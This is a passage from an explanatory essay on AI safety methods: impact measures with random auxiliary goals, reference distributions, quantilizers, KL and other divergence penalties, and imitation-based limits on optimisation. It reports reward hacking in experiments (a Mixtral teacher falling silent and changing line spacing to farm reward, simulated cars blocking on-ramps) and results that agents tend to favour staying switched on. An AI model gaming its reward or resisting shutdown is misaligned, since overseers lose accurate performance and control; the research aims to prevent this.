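Turner's explanation of why random goals work also depends on the description. He said on AXRP that he and several colleagues had proved that most reward functions tend to favour whichever choice leaves an agent with more possible outcomes. Staying switched on usually leaves more outcomes open than shutting down, so most reward functions favour staying on. A change in power therefore affects the agent's ability to achieve most goals, and an impact measure with random goals detects this effect.

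"Most" here means most of the reward functions that can give every state its own number. Turner later examined what happens when rewards depend only on features, as nearly all rewards that people write do. In one small map, going left leads to two end states and going right leads to three. The original theorem guarantees that at least half of the reward functions favour going right (more exactly, at least half of the ways of reassigning any given function's rewards among the states). Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the shape marked on the agent's square. Both end states on the left are triangles, while those on the right include a circle and a star. The guaranteed share then rises to two thirds, because the right side offers two shapes and the left side only one.

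Features can also weaken the result. If an agent has a thousand ways to survive for every way to die, reward functions over states may favour survival by 1,000 to 1, but the ratio is about 1 to 1 if the only features are surviving and dying. For some sets of features the theorem guarantees nothing, because no relabelling of the features on one side produces those on the other.

The tendency disappears for utility functions over complete histories of actions and observations, the kind used in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. In a world without chance, a robot with N possible sequences of actions has N possible histories, whether the vase is intact or broken. If each history gets an independent random utility, the best one averages N/(N + 1) in both cases. *Towards a New Impact Measure* instead took a weighted sum over all computable utility functions, so its result depends on the weights. Such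 weights are usually set by program length, which depends on the choice of computer.

Turner has since called this work technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because a network trained on a reward function needn't have that function as its goal. That criticism doesn't apply to an impact measure whose formula explicitly contains the reward functions.

Features can also bring back the problem of scales. Suppose the fan in the ventilation system can produce any rate from 0.2 to 5 air changes an hour. One fault would stop it from exceeding 3, and a different fault would stop it from going below 1/3. The auxiliary reward is w times a feature, where w is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

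| Feature | Average loss if rates above 3 become impossible | Average loss if rates below 1/3 become impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 | 0.07 |
| Residence time | 0.07 | 1 |

The first fault is 15 times as serious as the second when the feature is the rate, and the reverse is true when the feature is residence time. If the auxiliary rewards had assigned each fan setting its own random number, switching from rate to residence time would have made no difference, but the result would have depended on how finely the designer divided the settings.

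### The SafeLife experiment

The original method needed a separate reward for every state, which is impossible with billions of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test for side effects and said that impact measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward by creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The levels also contain fragile green patterns, which the reward ignores.

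Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the game with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, then learned to reduce a small greyscale version of each view to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain after each action. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

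The researchers used four sets of eight randomly generated levels for each task and averaged the results over several training runs. They measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of a level with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The table compares the agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
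|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, with more green patterns nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells, while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

In some of the still levels, where only the agent changes anything, penalizing the difference between the present grid and the starting one limited side effects better than measuring what the agent could attain. But the agent usually earned less reward under this penalty, and when yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned none. Measuring what the agent could attain was clearly better in a world that changes by itself.

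The agent reduced side effects without a list of things to protect, but the auxiliary reward was random only in a limited sense. An autoencoder that compresses each view into a single number has to encode whatever best distinguishes one view from another, and in SafeLife that includes large visible patterns. The researchers also tried a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, with no learned features. That removed 48% of the side effects in the levels with random yellow cells but made little difference in the other three tasks. They suggested that the learned number gave the reward more structure.

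Describing each view in more detail didn't help either. When the autoencoder summarised each view with up to 64 numbers, and the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of them, side effects mostly increased. The data suggested that these rewards were harder for the agent to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked worse than using one, although more had worked better in the small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this. The result makes it harder to argue that random goals protect people's interests by covering a wide range of possibilities.

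By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner was less optimistic about using impact measures to control very capable systems. He said the greatest danger from such a system is that it takes power from people, and he doubted that a penalty on a maximising agent could cleanly prevent that. Even with a perfect measure, companies would still have to decide how much impact to allow, and he expected competition to push some of them to allow too much.

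Recent work has moved towards choosing the auxiliary goals openly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces them with scores from overseers that the designer selects, such as smaller AI models, so the size of a change depends on what those overseers can detect.

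## Measuring extremeness against a reference distribution

With random auxiliary goals, the penalty for breaking a vase depended on how finely the designer divided the states. An agent can avoid part of that problem by comparing two probability distributions over the same states: the one its plan would produce and a reference distribution, such as one based on what people have usually done. A plan then counts as extreme if it makes some outcomes much more probable than the reference does.

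### The ratio of two densities

Suppose a state x has density p_X(x) under the plan and q_X(x) under the reference. If we replace x with z = f(x), where f is smooth and invertible, the change-of-variables formula divides both densities by the same factor:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)| and q_Z(f(x)) = q_X(x) / |f′(x)|,

so p_Z(f(x)) / q_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / q_X(x).

With several variables, the Jacobian determinants cancel in the same way.

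The logarithm of the ventilation system's rate has followed a standard normal distribution over the years. Suppose a new plan would move its mean to the logarithm of 5 and leave the spread unchanged. State A is a rate of 5.

| Variable | Reference density at A | Plan's density at A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.022 | 0.080 | 3.65 |
| Residence time | 0.546 | 1.995 | 3.65 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 0.109 | 0.399 | 3.65 |

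The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns these ratios into a single number for the whole plan. It is the average of log(p/q) over the states the plan produces. The ratio doesn't change with the coordinates, and neither do the probabilities of the states, so the average doesn't change either. Here it is 1.30 nats with any of the three variables. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

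Many other measures use only the ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general family of measures that average some function of the ratio over the reference distribution. The family includes the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio minus 1. Reparametrization leaves all of these measures unchanged for the same reason.

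This also explains why density alone failed. On a bounded region, a state's density is proportional to the ratio between that density and the density of a uniform distribution in the chosen coordinates. Density scoring therefore always used a reference distribution, but nobody had chosen it deliberately. Le Lan and Dinh in effect changed that reference when they redescribed the states to give them any densities they liked.

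### Merging and splitting states

The ratio can change when states merge. Suppose that under the family's habits the heating is off on half of all nights, on with the bedroom window open on a quarter, and on with the window closed on a quarter. The heating program plans to run the heating equally often but always with the window closed. If we list the closed-window nights second, the reference is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the plan is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The KL divergence in bits is

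½ log₂(½ / ½) + ½ log₂(½ / ¼) + 0 = 0.5.

If the program records only whether the heating is on, the last two states merge. Both distributions become (1/2, 1/2) and the divergence is 0.

Merging states can never raise the divergence. The divergence under the detailed description equals the divergence under the merged one plus the average divergence within the merged groups, and neither part can be negative. So the divergence an agent calculates from its own sensors is a lower limit on the divergence under a more detailed description. If the sensors can't detect gas, the agent may calculate a divergence of zero for a plan that fills the house with gas.

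Splitting states is less of a problem here than it was for auxiliary goals. Suppose a robot breaks the vase 1% of the time under the reference and 50% of the time under its plan. The divergence is 2.33 bits. Now suppose we distinguish eight arrangements of the shards, and each arrangement is as likely after a break under the plan as under the reference. Each is then 50 times as likely overall under the plan, just as a break was, so the divergence does not change.

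However, an agent has to do some merging. If a plan is certain to produce one exact ventilation rate, and the reference spreads its probability smoothly over all rates, the divergence is infinite. Every perfectly precise plan would then be equally extreme, including one that kept the rate at exactly 1.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which uses a reference distribution directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in this distribution by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its reference probability. With q = 1 it samples from the whole reference distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero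 reference probability.

The quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the reference distribution and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability, so it too can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. If an action drawn from the reference distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing one, even if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%.

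The designer doesn't need to know which actions are catastrophic. The way the actions are described doesn't matter either, as long as the description keeps them distinct, because the method uses only their reference probabilities and ranking.

The guarantee requires a reference that is safe in the situation the agent faces. If one in a hundred reference actions is catastrophic, the bound on the probability of catastrophe for q = 0.01 is 1, which gives no protection. Carey (2019) states the other assumptions in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*: true performance is the explicit reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out, and the hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrated actions. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q, and quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance.

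Hidden benefits weaken this guarantee. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden effect of +100 and the rest have −100, so the average is zero. If the explicit reward happens to rank the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. A companion post, *when to use quantilization*, describes this as the realistic case for a fully autonomous system, since its actions could have very large consequences, good or bad.

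Ordinary quantilizers also have trouble with long tasks, and MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent quantilizes each of 20 decisions separately with q = 0.5. A particular sequence of 20 actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the reference distribution, so the upper bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe rises to 1. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this but is much harder.

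Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the explicit reward was for leaning forwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn reward, produced a robot that leaned and fell over. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, trained on the best of 3,835 demonstrations, clearly beat both that robot and plain imitation. In the other two tasks, driving a car between hills and playing video pinball, quantilizers beat reinforcement learning but did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers were networks trained on samples, so they only approximated the ideal distribution. According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

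### Limiting the largest ratio or the average

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio of the plan's probabilities to those of the reference distribution. Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio under the plan. Neither measure changes under reparametrization, but they differ greatly in how well they protect against rare disasters.

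A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a largest ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Suppose we instead allow any plan whose divergence on a given measure is no greater than the quantilizer's. For each measure, the table shows the highest probability such a plan could give to a catastrophe whose reference probability is one in a million.

| What we limit | Limit (the quantilizer's own value) | Highest possible probability of catastrophe |
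|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that if an agent maximises its score under a limit on this distance, only the score-maximising actions become more likely than they were under the reference distribution, even when that distribution is perfectly trustworthy. So a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates can still be a poor guard against harm.

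The other three measures are Rényi divergences or simple functions of them. A Rényi divergence has a parameter α, called its order. Zhang and colleagues note that the divergence approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, corresponds to chi-squared at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows without limit. A higher order gives more weight to the outcomes whose probability the plan raises most.

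A reader commenting on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, an essay in favour of quantilizers, pointed out that almost every such penalty is the best choice for some worst-case problem. On this view, designers should ask which penalty fits the errors they expect. The probabilities in the table suggest that KL divergence suits moderate, widespread errors better than rare, catastrophic ones.

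### KL penalties and errors in the reward

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they commonly subtract β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026)) gives the standard derivation of the best policy under this penalty:

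π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the reference's probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward. If two answers have the same reference probability, as *GARDO* (2025) points out, only the reward decides between them. With β = 1, an answer that the reward model overrates by 3 points becomes about 20 times as likely as an equally good one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that the penalty is the same whichever answers are correct, so it keeps cheating rare only if cheating is already rare in the reference and the allowed divergence is small.

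Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more serious failure. They treated the measured reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, but no more true utility than the reference.

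For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, so an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to one in a hundred gains about 15 points of measured reward and incurs a penalty of 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000, it gains about the same reward with a penalty of only 0.0003 nats. Going further into the tail can make the penalty arbitrarily small. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 couldn't do this, because it can multiply a probability by at most 100, which raises one in a billion only to one in ten million.

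The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, it rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two public reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Giving the best of these as the answer 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02 points. But they doubted that real errors are independent of utility, and concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked.

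Whether a tail is heavy also depends on the scale of the reward. Replacing a reward with its logarithm, or cutting it off at some maximum, can make a heavy tail light. This is harmless if large values are only errors, but in Kwa and colleagues' example of a system that trades shares, large gains and losses are real. Cutting off that system's reward removes its incentive to avoid losses beyond the cut-off. So the protection the divergence gives can depend on how we measure value, even though the divergence itself doesn't depend on how we describe states.

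Zhang and colleagues change the divergence instead of the reward. They prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite. In their experiments, which included attacks that planted high-reward tokens, higher orders reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept measured reward closer to true reward than KL did.

### A learned imitator in a new situation

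All these results take the reference as given. But nobody has the exact distribution of human behaviour, so the reference is a model trained to predict it. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives the action a probability of 0.5%. The person's behaviour has a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats from the imitator, so the imitator is a good one by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

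This is worst in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Every hypothesis that fits the record has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, and then predicts whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit the record equally well, because E hasn't happened. This is the "grue" problem again, applied to human conduct instead of the colour of emeralds.

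If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer than the first's, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large. An agent that switches to maximising reward after E therefore has a total divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, however long it continues. If Δ is 40, a lifetime divergence limit of 40 bits can't rule out this switch. The same formula holds with more training data, which only makes the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and does so extremely slowly.

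No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher got more reward when the student's replies were more positive in tone. The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

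With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. The scoring model rated each of the student's silences as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of it. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it was silent less consistently.

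A policy can stay within 10 nats of a reference by always doing something that the reference does one time in 22,000. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. The policy was therefore probably much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

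Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about human behaviour that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If two hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001, the imitator uses 0.001. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of human behaviour is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the people being imitated. This is a form of risk-averse planning, applied to beliefs about human behaviour instead of beliefs about reward. It fits uncertainty-based caution well, but nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a large model.

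### Comparing visited states instead of actions

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as the reference and still end up in very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but over time the patient's glucose levels go far outside the healthy range.

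They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or taking each action in each state, with later times discounted. They assume that the measured reward has a correlation r with the true one over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If the new policy never goes anywhere the reference never goes, then, in standard deviations of each reward under the reference,

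gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in measured reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

They tested the idea in five settings. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

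| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
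| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

In traffic control, the measured reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Every penalty prevented the worst of this. In glucose control, only the penalties on visited states improved much on the reference. For language models that give a single answer, comparing actions is the same as comparing visited states, so the last row shows only the difference between KL and chi-squared. However, the researchers picked each penalty weight by its true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

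These experiments also show the effect of merging. When the chi-squared penalty covered states alone, it merged all the actions taken in a state and did much worse in traffic control (−2.18), somewhat worse in glucose control (−54.7) and slightly better in the pandemic setting (−10.68). Nobody can calculate occupancy ratios exactly in simulators this large, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimated the ratio from its output. The exact ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the estimate can reflect only differences the network has learned to detect.

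*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the worst case over every reward with the assumed correlation, which gives a tighter bound. In the example with χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In tests across five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies. But a correlation under the reference places no limit on the reward of a state that the reference never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. The agent would have to treat a harmless new state and a deadly one alike. One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This improves the results and shows which features the worst case depends on, but someone has to supply the features.

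Other methods measure distance from the reference directly in feature space. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's features inside the reward model and the average features of the reference model's answers. A nonlinear redescription of the features can again change this distance.

### Human habits, the recent past or doing nothing

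Even a perfect measure of divergence gives different results with different reference distributions. Suppose the family's house has been above 25 degrees on 12 of the last 1,000 days, and ten of those were in the last two weeks, during a heatwave. On each day next week, the house has a 90% chance of being that hot if the program leaves it alone, and a 1% chance if the program cools it.

| Reference | Chance of a hot day | Divergence if the program cools the house (nats) | Divergence if it leaves the house alone (nats) |
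|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 days | 1.2% | 0.00 | 3.66 |
| Last two weeks | 71% | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| Doing nothing | 90% | 2.22 | 0 |

The program classifies the hot house as extreme when its reference is the long record, but classifies cooling the house as extreme when it uses either of the other references. Changing the reference affects the results as much as switching between ventilation rate and residence time did.

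Human behaviour is the most popular reference, partly because people's habits already reflect much of what they care about. People rarely walk through vases, so a plan that frequently does so has a high divergence even if nobody lists vases as a feature. But this reference also makes common human harms count as ordinary and a cure that no doctor has thought of count as extreme. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that such penalties need a reference that already performs fairly well. If the reference performs poorly, a strong penalty keeps the agent's performance poor, and a weak penalty lets it exploit errors in the reward.

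Using the recent past as the reference allows more progress but also drift. If each round of training may double the odds of some behaviour relative to the round before, ten rounds can multiply them by 1,024. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) studies a version of this in language models, replacing the reference with the current policy several times during training. In theory, k rounds with penalty weight β lead to the same final policy as a single round with weight β/k. In the experiments, the measured rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the moving reference. The researchers attribute this to the path that training takes, which the theory leaves out. The result is encouraging for training, but it doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves from where it started.

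Using inaction as the reference has the same drawbacks as using it as a baseline for impact measures. In particular, preventing a disaster counts as extreme, because the disaster would otherwise have happened.

Some methods use safe examples in place of a reference policy. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) have an agent forecast how it would behave with and without learning from each new experience. The agent scores both forecasts by its current estimate of reward and rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In the three tasks with simulated robots, it did far better than a policy that stayed exactly as it was after initial training. But the agent needs initial data that contain no cheating.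 For the four grid worlds, the researchers produced such data by removing the opportunity to cheat, which they could do only because they knew what it was.

### Does a reference solve the problem or move it?

There is a strong case that a reference distribution solves the problem where data are plentiful. Designers no longer have to defend a scale for each variable, and they can check the reference by observing what people do. They can also debate whether the last month or the last ten years is a better guide to ordinary life, which is a more meaningful question than whether to record a rate or its reciprocal. Density scoring already compared states with a uniform reference that nobody had chosen, so choosing one deliberately is an improvement.

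The case against using a reference distribution is strongest in unfamiliar states, where the agent most needs the warning. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* recommends using an imitation of human behaviour as the reference and setting q by how accurate the agent's value estimates have been in tests. But it concedes that such tests provide little information about situations that never occur in the training data, where the agent has to rely on prior information about how similar the new situation is to the old ones. The essay suggests that an agent could become less certain the further a state is from its training data, and says this would be easy to learn. But this brings back distance, which depends on which features are used and how they are scaled.

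In the boiler example, the record contains only days with the family's old boiler, so a reference taken directly from it gives zero probability to the new boiler at 20 degrees and at 35. Both plans therefore have infinite divergence from the reference. To compare them, the program has to extend the reference to the new boiler. If the extension keeps the family's preferred temperature, 35 degrees is extreme. If it keeps the usual dial setting, which was near full power, 20 degrees is extreme. Once the program had a reference for the new boiler, the ratio of densities would be the same in every coordinate system, but the record doesn't determine which reference to use.

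More evidence can settle the matter here. The family could run the new boiler themselves for a month, and the program could use the records of what they did. This works because people can safely try a boiler and turn it down if they are too hot. Such records can't be collected for a state that nobody could safely try or that people have no means of reaching.
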